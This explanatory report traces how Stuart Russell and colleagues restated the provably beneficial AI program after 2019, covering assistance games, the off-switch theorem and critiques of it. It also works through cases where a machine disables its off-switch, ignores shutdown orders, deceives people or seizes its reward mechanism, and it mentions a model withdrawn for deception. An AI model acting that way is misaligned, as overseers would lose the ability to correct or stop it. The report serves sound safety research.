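# How the proponents of provably beneficial AI have restated their program since 2019

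## What did the program claim in 2019?

Provably beneficial AI is an approach to AI in which a machine tries to satisfy people's preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. The name comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and lead author of the widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. "Provably" means that one should be able to prove mathematically, under stated assumptions, that people are better off with the machine. Russell set out the approach for general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019), which this report uses as the baseline for judging what he and his colleagues have said since.

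Russell developed much of the mathematics behind the book with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel. All four were at Berkeley when they wrote the two founding papers in 2016, and they were based at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). In his January 2017 slides, *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell wrote that the center aimed to "reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems".

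According to a January 2020 profile in Quanta Magazine, the idea goes back to 2014. Russell was on sabbatical in Paris, riding the metro to choir rehearsal, when he decided that the purpose of AI should be the overall quality of human experience. That left open how a machine could know what that quality consists in. A few months later, talking with the philosopher Nick Bostrom at a meeting in the German foreign ministry, he saw a possible answer in inverse reinforcement learning, a technique he had developed in 1998. It infers the goal that would explain what someone does.

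### The standard model and the King Midas problem

According to Russell, most AI follows what he calls the standard model, in which people build a machine that optimizes, give it an objective, and let it run. He finds the same model in control theory, economics, operations research and statistics.

People cannot write down everything they want. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and he got exactly that. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) pairs the myth with an example from Russell's textbook, in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt and its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. The King Midas problem is this gap between the objective people state and the outcome they want, which arises when a machine is good enough at pursuing the stated objective.

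The gap does little harm with weak machines, because someone can switch the machine off, fix the objective and try again. A capable machine has a reason to prevent that, because almost any objective is easier to achieve while the machine is running. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He also expects such a machine to gather resources and perhaps to deceive people about its objective. He stresses that this behavior follows from planning optimally for a wrong objective and doesn't require consciousness or malice.

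Russell's proposal is meant for the people who design AI. If we had to work out how to control a highly intelligent machine that already existed, he writes, "we would be toast". So the program helps only if designers adopt it from the start.

### Three principles

Russell offers three principles in place of the standard model. He intends them as a design guide for researchers and developers, not as laws for a machine to obey.

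1. "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." The machine puts no value on its own survival or welfare, except so far as people want it kept in working order.
2. "The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." A machine that is sure of its objective has no reason to ask whether a plan is acceptable, and no reason to stop when people shout at it.
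3. "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior." What people choose is evidence of what they want, so a machine can start out ignorant and become useful.

Russell uses "preferences" to cover anything a person cares about, however far in the future, including the welfare of other people and of animals. He asks the reader to imagine two films, each showing in full a future life the reader might lead. A person who could watch both could say which life is better, or that neither is. He also rules out a single approved set of values. The machine should learn to predict each person's preferences separately, without adopting them as its own. A robot that sees someone drink coffee every morning should learn that the person wants coffee, but should not start wanting coffee itself.

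Russell rejected a simpler proposal from the logician Moshe Vardi, who had suggested writing a prohibition into the task itself, so that the robot's goal becomes fetching the coffee while not disabling its off-switch. Russell replied with what he calls the loophole principle. If a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to bring something about, people will generally fail to write a rule that stops it, much as legislatures fail to write tax law without loopholes. The robot could, for example, leave its switch untouched but surround it with a moat full of piranhas. In 2019 he therefore wanted machines with a positive incentive to defer, and he put little trust in lists of forbidden acts. This argument bears directly on the red lines that the proponents took up later.

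### The assistance game

Inverse reinforcement learning gets part of the way to a machine of this kind, but it assumes the person is acting alone and unobserved. A surgeon with a student in the room behaves differently. She explains, points out mistakes to avoid, and describes what she would do if something went wrong. An algorithm that interprets all this as the most efficient way to perform surgery will be wrong.

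Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore put the human and the machine into one game. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, and Russell's book uses the plainer name, assistance game. It has these parts:

- two players, a human and a machine;
- a set of states the world can be in, and a set of actions for each player;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions;
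- a reward function with a parameter θ, which stands for the human's preferences. Both players receive the same reward, but only the human knows θ;
- a prior, meaning the probabilities of the possible starting states and values of θ before the machine has seen any evidence. Both players know the prior;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which settles how much later rewards count.

Play begins with a draw of the starting state and θ from the prior. The human sees θ and the machine does not. At each step both players observe the state, choose an action, and see what the other chose; then the world moves to a new state. The machine's policy can depend on the states and actions it has observed but not on the rewards, so it has to infer θ from what the human does. It does this by Bayes' rule:

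P(θ | action) ∝ P(action | θ) × P(θ)

Under this rule, the machine raises the probability of preferences that would have made the human's action likely. The term P(action | θ) models how a person with given preferences behaves. The rule does not guarantee that this model or the prior is right, and an error in either is a misspecification.

The 2016 paper gives an example in which a human can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each, and a machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, and the machine initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Suppose the human makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3, and the machine sees her do so. This narrows θ to between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. The machine then makes 90 staples, because their expected value is 90 × 5/6 = 75, compared with 50 for fifty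 of each and 15 for ninety paperclips.

The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach, without anyone programming a teaching rule. If θ = 0.49, a staple is worth slightly more than a paperclip. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But two staples would lead the machine to make ninety more, worth 45.9, while one of each would lead it to make fifty of each, worth 50. She does better to make one of each and give up 0.02 on her own turn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues computed that in the best joint solution she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.446 to 0.554.

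Russell uses the same game in the book, with a human named Harriet and a robot named Robbie. Robbie never learns exactly how much Harriet values a paperclip, yet he acts just as he would if he knew. In its narrowest form, the program's claim is Russell's conclusion that Robbie is provably beneficial to Harriet, given the game's assumptions and provided that Harriet plays correctly.

The experimental support in 2016 was modest. In a simulated grid world, an algorithm playing the human steered a robot for the first half of the time, and the robot then had to act alone from a random starting point. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, demonstrations chosen to teach gave the robot a better estimate of the reward function than demonstrations that merely collected the most reward, on all three measures used. Because the demonstrator was an algorithm, the result is about the mathematics of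 the game and is not evidence about whether people teach this way.

Solving larger games is hard. The authors proved that an assistance game reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker, in which the machine needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ. This saves a great deal of computation, but the optimal solution requires human and machine to agree on their strategies in advance, which the authors called "clearly infeasible in reality". In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, including Russell, reduced the computation by a further exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. So the group was working on at least one of its idealizations before the book came out.

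### The off-switch game

The best-known result concerns a much smaller game. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a machine has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing human oversight, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the human to allow the plan or switch the machine off.

Suppose the machine gives its plan a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the human and a 0.4 probability of being worth −20. The human knows which it is.

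| The machine's choice | If the plan is worth +10 (probability 0.6) | If the plan is worth −20 (probability 0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring scores highest because the human lets the plan go ahead when it is good, which contributes 0.6 × 10 = 6, and presses the switch when it is bad, which contributes nothing. The machine doesn't need an instinct to obey, because it is scored by her payoff and her decision gives it information it lacks.

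For any plan of uncertain value U, write E for the expected value by the machine's own lights. Deferring to a human who decides correctly is worth E[max(U, 0)], and the gain over the machine's best alternative is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

An equivalent form shows where the gain comes from:

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }

In this example, a machine that defers gains 6 over switching itself off, because it keeps the good outcomes, and 8 over acting at once, because it avoids the bad ones. Its gain over the best alternative is the smaller of the two, so Δ = 6. Neither gain can be negative, and both are positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to the plan helping and some to it doing harm.

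In the book, Russell gives the example of a hotel booking that Robbie, the machine, might make for Harriet. Robbie thinks the booking's value to her could be anywhere from −40 to +60, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth +10 on average. Asking Harriet first is worth +18, because there is a 60 percent chance that she approves, and the average value is then +30. Robbie therefore does better by asking, even though it expects its plan to be good.

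A machine that is certain of its plan's value gains nothing by deferring to a human. If it is sure the plan is worth +10, it expects +10 whether it acts or defers to a perfectly rational human. If it suspects even slightly that she might err, acting becomes the better choice.

The theorem assumes that the human knows what the plan is worth to her, allows it exactly when its value is not negative, and has the same payoff as the machine. It also assumes that waiting does not lower the payoff and that the game consists of a single decision. The machine strictly prefers to defer only if it also assigns some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted a further limit, which is that the human's decision is the machine's only source of information about the objective. With another source, the machine might have reason to disable its switch,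 collect that information, and then decide.

The theorem also depends on the machine modelling the human as someone who chooses on the merits. If she decided by coin flip, deferring in the example above would be worth the average of −2 and 0, which is −1, and the machine would do better to switch itself off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) instead models the exchange as communication from human to robot, and reaches the same result as the theorem when the human is fully rational. The serious disputes about the theorem are over what happens when its conditions fail.

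### What "provably" meant

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ended their 2016 paper on assistance games by proposing to "design machines that provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". By 2019 Russell was more guarded. On the opening page of the chapter "Provably Beneficial AI", he called the phrase "an aspiration rather than a promise".

Russell sketches the theorem he would like. Given a description of a machine's components, how they connect to one another and to the world, and how they learn, the theorem would establish that, with very high probability, the machine's behaviour comes very close in value to the best that any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities could achieve for people. It would have to remain true however intelligent the components became. Russell adds that the field is a long way from proving anything like it for really intelligent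 machines in the real world.

He also acknowledges that a proof can be valid and still fail to protect anyone. Cryptographers have proved digital protocols secure, but attackers have recovered passwords by listening to the keyboard, which the proofs did not rule out because they treated a physical process as purely digital. Similarly, a machine whose software cannot rewrite its own code could learn to persuade people to rewrite it. He concedes that researchers lack a clear mathematical definition of what it means for a real machine to have a purpose, such as satisfying Harriet's preferences.

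Russell wrote that attempting general regulation of AI would make sense only once researchers had a design for systems that are, as far as possible, provably safe and beneficial. He thought such a design was the best contribution researchers could make. He expected commercial pressure to help, since a domestic robot that cooked the family cat could ruin its whole industry, but he also saw that competition pushes companies and states to cut corners.

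### What Russell left open

*Human Compatible* contains long passages on what the theory could not yet handle. These passages deserve as much attention as the theorems, because critics have since raised many of the same points.

Russell acknowledges on page 189 that the theorems assume a rational human and that no such human exists. He compares this to an engineer's assumption that a beam is perfectly rigid, but says his own assumption is probably much worse because people are not even close to rational. He says the insights survive some randomness in human behaviour, but calls it "far from clear" what happens with the complexities of real people. In the off-switch game, the more randomly Harriet behaves, the more uncertain Robbie must be before deferring to her, and a self-driving car should not let a two-year-old passenger switch it off on the freeway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made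 the same point in 2016 with the example of a toddler in a car.

Preferences also change. Adults do not have the preferences they were born with, and Russell says that this plasticity "presents a serious philosophical challenge to the very idea of provably beneficial AI". In the book's first chapter, he argues that social-media algorithms built to maximize clicks succeed by changing users so that their clicks become easier to predict. A machine built to satisfy preferences could likewise change them so that they are easier to satisfy. In a Quanta Magazine profile a few months after publication, Russell named two major challenges, irrational behaviour and changing preferences.

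The basic game has only one human, while the world has billions who want incompatible things. Russell gives an example of what goes wrong if a machine serves only its owner. Harriet has double-booked her anniversary dinner with a meeting, so her machine, Robbie, delays the other guest's plane. Russell leans towards giving everyone's preferences equal weight, but admits that this has its own difficulties. He writes that work on fitting the theory to real human beings, in all their variety, "has barely started".

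Misuse follows from the same setup. If Harriet is unscrupulous, a loyal Robbie will steal for her. Making her legally liable only gives Robbie a reason to avoid detection. If she enjoys other people's suffering, a machine that satisfies her preferences will look for ways to cause it. Quanta's profile noted that bad people's preferences were missing from Russell's short list of challenges, but he had already discussed them in the book, around page 216. He was bluntest in his September 2020 slides, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, where he described misuse and overuse as "completely unsolved".

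Russell also admits that Robbie will stop deferring once he has learned enough about Harriet. This admission gets less notice but may matter most for the off-switch theorem, and the objection that critics call fully updated deference starts from it. It is harmless for Robbie to stop deferring if his prior gave some probability to Harriet's true preferences, because he ends up certain of the truth, but if the prior ruled them out, he ends up certain of something false. For example, if Harriet values paperclips at 12 cents and Robbie is convinced from the outset that the figure lies between 25 and 75, he will settle on 25 and, as his certainty grows, behave more and more like the fixed-objective machines he was meant to replace. Russell's remedy is to exclude nothing that is logically possible, including preferences about things the designers never thought of, such as the colour of the sky.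 He knew of no working machine that could do this.

### Five verdicts on a critique

With so much already on the page in 2019, an admission made in 2023 or 2026 may be no change at all. Proponents who meet a critique can do any of five things with it:

- *Conceded*: they changed or withdrew a claim they had made.
- *Already granted in 2019*: Russell had made the critic's point himself in *Human Compatible*. If he repeats it later, that is no new concession, even when he puts it more strongly.
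- *Narrowed*: they kept the claim but attached a condition to it. "An uncertain machine will defer" becomes narrower, for instance, if they add "provided that its prior does not exclude the true preferences".
- *Rejected*: they answered the critique and kept the claim as it was.
- *Set aside*: they moved to another subject, such as regulation, and left the critique unanswered.

These verdicts record only how the proponents responded to each critique. The proponents may have rejected sound critiques or conceded ones that were weaker than they thought.

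## How did its authors reword the case after 2019?

Since *Human Compatible*, Russell has explained the approach to UN delegates, radio listeners, scholars in other fields, students and reporters. He still wants machines that pursue people's objectives without assuming they know what those objectives are. Most of his rewording makes explicit something that the 2016 mathematics already allowed, but one change goes further. In 2019 he described the machine as "initially" uncertain about human preferences, while in the later versions its uncertainty never ends.

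### From values to preferences

Russell's January 2017 slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, list the three principles under the heading "Three simple ideas". In the slides, the machine's objective is to realize human "values", and human behavior is the "best source" of information about them. The book uses "preferences" and "ultimate source" instead.

Russell changed the first word because people kept asking him whose values he meant to put in. Nathan Gardels's Noema article *Human-Compatible AI* reprints the passage of the book that explains the change. In ordinary speech, values are what people use to settle moral dilemmas, but Russell wanted only the technical sense from economics and AI, where value is roughly the same as utility and measures how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". He wrote that putting values into a machine was exactly the mistake he was warning against, because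 getting them slightly wrong could be catastrophic.

The new word did not end the misunderstanding. Gardels had argued in an earlier essay that people share no single conception of the good life, so AI has no universal values to align with. Russell replied that nobody he knows in the field plans to install a single set of values. He added that when people's preferences conflict, someone has to make trade-offs, whether an AI system, the UN or Microsoft. He therefore rejected the criticism as aimed at a view he doesn't hold, but did not resolve the problem of conflicting preferences.

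Later texts use a plainer term and define it in terms of "preferences". Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022), an essay for the journal Daedalus, mostly uses "objectives", which it defines as "preferences among lotteries over complete futures". A lottery is a set of possible futures, each with a probability. The book's thought experiment with two films yields only a ranking, but lotteries add risk, which makes it possible to measure how strong a preference is. If someone would accept a 10 percent chance of a terrible future for a 90 percent chance of a wonderful one, but would refuse at 20 percent, that shows how much worse the terrible future is for her. The theorems need this information because a machine cannot compute an expected value from a ranking alone.

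### From numbered principles to prose

Russell also stopped numbering the principles in many of his talks and essays. In 2020 he gave a keynote at the online AI for Good summit of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. According to ITU's *Is ‘provably beneficial’ AI possible?*, he said that the machine's goal is to help a person achieve her preferences, and that only the person knows what those are. ITU's writer added that such a machine will ask permission before taking any action, and that communities will have to agree on what the preferences might be. Neither claim follows from the theory, because in an assistance game the machine asks when the answer is worth having. Robbie would not ask Harriet about a hotel he was sure she wanted. Communities don't have to agree on a list either, since the machine is supposed to learn each person's preferences separately.

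Quanta Magazine had simplified the idea differently that January, saying that the machine's only goal is to learn more about what people prefer. In the theory, the machine learns people's preferences in order to satisfy them. A machine that valued learning for its own sake might run experiments on people to find out what they dislike most.

Russell returned to numbered principles in the fourth of his 2021 Reith Lectures, an annual BBC series. According to *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, a summary on a socialist website, the EU had asked him whether Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics could become actual law. He called them illogical and unworkable and offered three principles of his own. In the summary's version, a machine can never assume that preferences are fixed and known, and it must always let people switch it off. In the founding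 papers, a theorem showed that a machine would let people switch it off under certain conditions. Here it reads like a rule, though that may be the summarizer's wording.

In *If We Succeed*, Russell turned his list of principles into an argument. He reasoned that machines should pursue our objectives, and that because these objectives are in us and not in the machines, the machines will "necessarily" be uncertain about them. Human behavior provides evidence of what our objectives are. The second principle therefore follows from the first. Russell still reprinted the list word for word elsewhere that year.

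The second principle requires the designer to make the machine keep track of what it doesn't know about our preferences. Russell has remarked that it is less a principle than a statement of fact, but this undersells it. Machines do lack full knowledge of our preferences, but a designer can still build one that acts as if it had that knowledge, as happens in the standard model.

Some later accounts include only two of the three ideas. ITU's report leaves out behavior as the source of evidence, and so does the summary introducing ERR's *TI pioneer*, a late 2026 interview with Russell by Estonia's public broadcaster. The summary describes a machine that is never fully certain of its objective and that acts in the interests of all humanity, not just its user. Journalists condensed both accounts, and Russell went through all three ideas, without numbering them, in a 2023 Berkeley lecture, *How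 Not To Destroy the World With AI*, so the shorter accounts are poor evidence that he has dropped one.

| Version | What the machine is for | How uncertain it is | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, 2017 slides | Realizing human values | Initially uncertain | Human behavior, the "best source" |
| *Human Compatible*, 2019 | Realizing human preferences | Initially uncertain | Human behavior, the "ultimate source" |
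| 2020 keynote, as reported by ITU | Helping a person achieve her preferences | Only the person knows them | Not mentioned |
| 2021 Reith Lecture, in summary | Realizing human preferences | Can never assume they are fixed and known | What people say, general behavior, written records |
| Russell, 2022 essay | Pursuing our objectives | Necessarily uncertain | Behavior "broadly construed" |
| Russell, 2023 lecture | Achieving our objectives | Always considerably uncertain | Behavior, including commands, prohibitions and the written record |
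| 2026 interview, as summarized by ERR | Serving the interests of all humanity | Never entirely certain | Not mentioned |

### What counts as behavior

Russell's 2022 essay gives the longest list of evidence about human preferences: choices, inaction, commands, requests, guidance, permissions, artifacts and social structures. This is a smaller change to the third principle than it seems, because the 2019 version already called human behavior the "ultimate" source of information. If "ultimate" means that other evidence derives from behavior, rather than that behavior is the best evidence, then a law, a novel or a garden fence also counts, because people made it.

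The idea predates the list. In the 2017 slides, Russell cited the vast amount of evidence about what people do, and about other people's attitudes to it, as a reason for optimism. He made the same point more memorably in 2023, when he described humanity's written record as one of people doing things "and other people being upset about it".

The slides also use the idea that a signal is evidence to address wireheading. A capable reinforcement learning machine may seize whatever mechanism delivers its rewards. Russell's answer is that a reward signal is a human action that carries information about the true reward. A machine whose objective is the signal itself does best by pressing the reward button, but one that treats the signal as evidence about its objective would learn nothing by pressing the button and would lose a source of information.

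None of this requires a new theory. The 2016 game never restricted the human to silent demonstrations, and a command can be one of her actions. For several pieces of evidence e₁, …, eₙ that are independent once the preferences θ are given, Bayes' rule becomes:

P(θ | e₁, …, eₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(e₁ | θ) × … × P(eₙ | θ)

Each term on the right needs its own model of how people's preferences produce that kind of evidence. "You may use the car" suggests that the speaker wouldn't mind, not that she wants the machine to drive. An unbroken vase in a busy room suggests that people have been walking around it. Social structures are much harder to interpret, because a law can reflect a majority's wishes, a minority's power or an old compromise that nobody likes. Russell also observes in the same essay that culture and propaganda shape people's preferences to suit existing power structures. A machine using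 the longer list has more evidence to learn from, but it can also misread that evidence in more ways.

### The standard model as a special case

Russell still calls the standard model a mistake, but in the 2022 essay he also describes it as an "extreme special case" of the new one. This is mathematically correct, because if the machine's prior gives probability 1 to a single set of preferences, nothing the human does can change that probability, and the machine optimizes a fixed objective, as in the standard model.

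A subtler objection is that a machine with an uncertain objective could average over the possibilities, so the new model adds nothing. Russell accepts this when the uncertainty can never be resolved, but says the objection fails when the machine can get more evidence. He mentions medical treatment as a field in which the machine doesn't initially know the relevant preferences. Suppose a machine must recommend treatment A or B and assigns equal probability to two possibilities: the patient cares mainly about living longer, or mainly about comfort.

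| | Patient wants a longer life | Patient wants comfort | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Treatment B | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Ask, then choose | 10 | 8 | 9 |

If the machine cannot ask, it recommends B, and so would a machine with the fixed objective "A is worth 5 and B is worth 6". If it can ask at no cost, it can expect 9, and the fixed-objective machine still settles for 6. In general, when evidence e about θ will arrive before the machine picks an action a,

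E[max over a of E[U(a, θ) | e]] ≥ max over a of E[U(a, θ)]

The two sides are equal when no possible evidence would change the machine's choice. Russell therefore sees the main difference between the models as the flow of information about preferences from people to machines while the machines are running. He calls the new model "binary", because it couples a machine to a human, and the old one "unary".

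Presenting the standard model as a special case makes the proposal easier for other researchers to accept, since it doesn't imply that their work on chess or route-finding was wrong. The proposal would still give them a lot of work, because Russell wants each area of AI, from search to reinforcement learning, rebuilt without assuming that the objective is known.

Russell allows the old model wherever people can reasonably suppose that they have specified the relevant objectives completely and correctly within the machine's scope of action. He illustrated this in an October 2026 interview with the technology news site The Information, which InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) summarized in Ukrainian. A robot that can only drive around a laboratory can safely take orders to go to the elevator or fetch a visitor, because people can foresee most of what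 might follow. It is hard to know when objectives meet this condition, because even a machine with few permitted actions can have wide effects. By Russell's own account, social-media algorithms only choose what to show next, yet they learned to change their users.

Russell's textbook went through the same correction. In the preface to the fourth edition, which they put together in 2019 and published in 2020, he and Peter Norvig no longer assume that the objective is fixed and known to the machine. When ERR's interviewer asked whether he regretted not building safety and ethics into the book by 2010, Russell added "or even in 1994", the year he gives for the first edition. He and Norvig had organized that edition around the intelligent agent, which perceives and acts, and had shown how earlier work in AI fitted the framework. He told ERR he had failed to notice that the agent always had to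 maximize some measure of performance. That works for finding the shortest route, winning a game or picking up a cup, but it fails in the real world because nobody can fit everything that matters into one measure.

He added that the first edition already contained examples of the problem, and began to describe a small robot vacuum cleaner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took their dirt-dumping vacuum robot from the same textbook. It is unusual for the lead author of a field's main textbook to admit such an error. But the error lies in the model he now wants to replace, so admitting it supports his program and concedes nothing to its critics.

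### What the theorems were said to show

The claims about proof also changed, and the later ones are not always more careful. In 2017 Russell proposed that researchers define a formal problem, assume that the robot solves it arbitrarily well, prove that the human is better off with the robot, and then gradually make the problem more realistic. He labelled this a "desired theorem".

By 2022 Russell could list results, some of them conditional. Under certain assumptions about the "support and bias" of the machine's prior, a robot that solves an assistance game has nonnegative value to people, meaning that they are, on average, no worse off with the robot than without it. The support of a prior is the set of preferences to which it gives some probability, so one requirement is that the machine must not have ruled out people's true preferences. Bias is a systematic lean in the wrong direction.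 This result is weaker than the theorem Russell had wanted in 2017, and much weaker than the one he sketched in the book. The book had already raised the problem behind the condition on the prior, explaining what happens when Robbie, its example robot, has ruled out the right price for a paperclip.

Another result in the essay is that the machine will generally avoid changing parts of the world whose value it doesn't know. Even if it knows nothing about what people want, it will still take actions that widen their options. Russell wrote that an uncertain robot has a "nonnegative" incentive to let people turn it off, which means the incentive could be zero.

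In the 2023 lecture, Russell said that the robot's incentive to leave the human a choice is "positive" provided that the robot is uncertain how she will choose. That condition is too loose if taken literally, because a human who flips a coin is also unpredictable. The robot needs to expect her choice to track whether its plan is good. Russell was more careful a moment later, when he said that the robot closes off her choice only when it has perfect knowledge of human preferences. He then corrected himself to include the case where it believes it has that knowledge. Much of the later dispute is about machines that hold this belief wrongly.

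### Regretting the word "alignment"

Russell restated the case in October 2026, just after OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra. Tests had shown that the model was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. In The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, Russell commented, "I think it's about time". According to InternetUA, he also said he regretted the term for aligning goals that he had first used in 2014. The English term is almost certainly "value alignment", which heads one of his 2017 slides. He explained that people take it to mean that the only solution is a machine that matches them perfectly, knows exactly what they want and helps them get it, which he called unattainable. He also rejected the idea that people can align a system once and then leave it to run by itself.

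Alongside The Information's headline, this could look as if Russell is giving up. The term "alignment" dates from 2014, when he also conceived the program. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented the assistance game as a formal definition of the value alignment problem. If Russell now says that alignment cannot succeed, it is fair to ask what remains of the program.

Most of the case still holds if perfect alignment is impossible, as Russell thinks. An assistance game is a theory of how a machine should act when it does not know exactly what people want, and that uncertainty is the second principle. Perfect alignment would make the principle unnecessary, so Russell has all the more reason to insist on it. He had said nearly the same thing three years earlier in *How Not To Destroy the World With AI*, where he complained that the word "alignment" suggests people will align the machine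 "and then off they go", which he said would never happen in practice. He argued that there are whole areas of the universe where people have no experience, have left no evidence of how they would choose, and don't know their own preferences. He still used the word himself about fifteen minutes later, when he said that imitating humans is not alignment.

Russell had already accepted in the 2019 book that a machine may never learn human preferences completely. In his example, Robbie never learns exactly what a paperclip is worth to Harriet, but helps her anyway. The position does differ from the earliest papers, where Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hoped for provable convergence, because a machine that always remains considerably uncertain never fully converges. The proponents therefore still need to explain how far the machine's estimate of people's preferences can be off. To prove that people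 are better off with an imperfectly informed machine, they would have to limit the harm its remaining errors can do, and Russell gives no figure for that limit in his remarks.

The change from "initially" to "always" only partly answers the objection that a machine will stop deferring once it has learned enough. Nothing in the assistance game prevents a machine from becoming certain, so permanent uncertainty is either a prediction about the real world or a requirement for whoever designs the prior. A machine's incentive to leave its off-switch alone also depends on doubt about its current plan, and it can be quite sure about that plan, rightly or wrongly, while remaining deeply unsure what people would want on another planet.

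## Will a machine that is unsure of our preferences let us switch it off?

Under the off-switch theorem of 2016, a machine will let a human switch it off if it is unsure of its plan and she knows what the plan is worth to her. Critics accept the proof but doubt that real machines and people will meet its conditions. Designers may give the machine wrong assumptions about what people can want, people may reach for the switch by mistake, and the machine may learn what it needs to know without leaving the decision to them.

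### Wrong assumptions

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, worked out what can happen after a programming error. In his example, the machine can take a safe action worth 1 to the human, or it can gamble. The gamble is worth 2 − 52θ to her, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so she gets either 2 or −50. She knows θ and can give orders, which the machine may follow or ignore. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error, in which case the machine calculates 2 + 52θ and does not account for the possibility of a mistake.

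The faulty machine is uncertain about θ and assigns the right probabilities to both values. But it values the gamble at either 2 or 54, both better than the safe action, so nothing it could learn about θ would change its choice. Adding an off-switch doesn't help. Shutting down is worth 0, which looks worse than the gamble whatever θ is, so the machine treats a shutdown order as a mistake. In 5 percent of games, the machine is faulty and θ is 1. She then loses 50 from the gamble, which lowers her average result by 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, she loses on average however well she plays.

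People often describe this problem as a prior that rules out the true preferences. Carey put the error in the reward formula and left the prior over θ correct, but the effect is the same. When θ is 1, none of the preferences the machine considers are the human's.

He then tried several repairs. If programmers hard-code the machine to obey shutdown orders, she can order the safe action first and a shutdown second. A sound machine takes the safe action and earns her 1, while a faulty one starts the gamble and then shuts down, earning her 0, so she averages 0.9. This works until the machine can bypass the point where she can stop it. A faulty machine does so because it expects her to sometimes order a shutdown by mistake.

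Rewarding the machine with 100 for shutting down is no better, because sound machines then shut down too. A subtler scheme, utility indifference, rewards the machine for shutting down with exactly what it would expect to receive by carrying on. Under Carey's version, a machine leaves its switch alone if avoiding it would lose the machine 0.01, but avoids it if doing so would gain 0.01, perhaps by putting the switch's parts to another use.

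Carey concluded that as little code as possible should have to be correct for shutdown to work. He preferred relying on one small module that people can verify over a guarantee that holds only if the entire prior and reward function are right. The proponents' later interest in cryptographic off-switches follows the same logic.

Russell's remedy in 2019 was to widen the machine's prior over human preferences until it excluded nothing. His 2022 essay places a condition on the prior's "support and bias", but only for the claim that people are no worse off with the machine. His next claim, about the off-switch, has no such condition, for a mathematical reason. The machine calculates the gain from deferring, Δ, using its own probabilities, so a wrong prior cannot make Δ negative as long as the machine models the human as perfectly rational.

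But a wrong prior can make Δ zero. A machine that believes its plan is worth either 2 or 54 gains nothing by asking, just like one that is certain of the value. The condition on the prior therefore covers Carey's point only as it applies to human benefit. The off-switch claim alone omits that the same error can remove the incentive to defer.

### Human error

In the earlier example, the plan had a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 and was otherwise worth −20. Raise that chance to 0.95. Acting at once is now worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, deferring is worth

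9.5 × (1 − e) − 1 × e = 9.5 − 10.5e

This falls below 8.5 once e passes 1/10.5, so the machine overrides anyone who errs more than about 9.5 percent of the time.

The same algebra works for any plan. Let G be the contribution of the good outcomes to the plan's expected value and L the size of the contribution of the bad ones. The machine strictly prefers to defer only if

e < min(G, L) / (G + L)

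| Probability that the plan is worth +10 | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Highest error rate the machine tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14e | 43% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |

In the first row, a machine facing a less reliable human switches itself off. In the other two it goes ahead without her. The more confident the machine is, the less human error it takes to make it stop deferring. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a gentler model in 2016, in which people err less often when more is at stake.)

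Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that however small the chance of a misleading answer, a sufficiently confident machine will do better by acting than by asking first. Neth uses Russell's own hotel example. Suppose the machine thinks the booking is worth anything from −10 to +90 to the customer, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking a customer who never errs is worth 40.5. An error rate of about 1.2 percent cancels that small gain. Even a customer who isn't foolish can mislead the machine if she mumbles, lies, deceives herself about what she wants, or answers strategically.

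Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their theorem to the standard result in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Neth shows that the comparison fails when the human's signals can mislead. A machine that defers gets information but gives up the option of ignoring it, so it can have a reason not to defer even when it loses nothing by hearing the answer. In the hotel example with a 2 percent error rate, deferring is worth about 39.7, while hearing the customer's answer and then deciding is worth 40, because the machine would book regardless of what she said.

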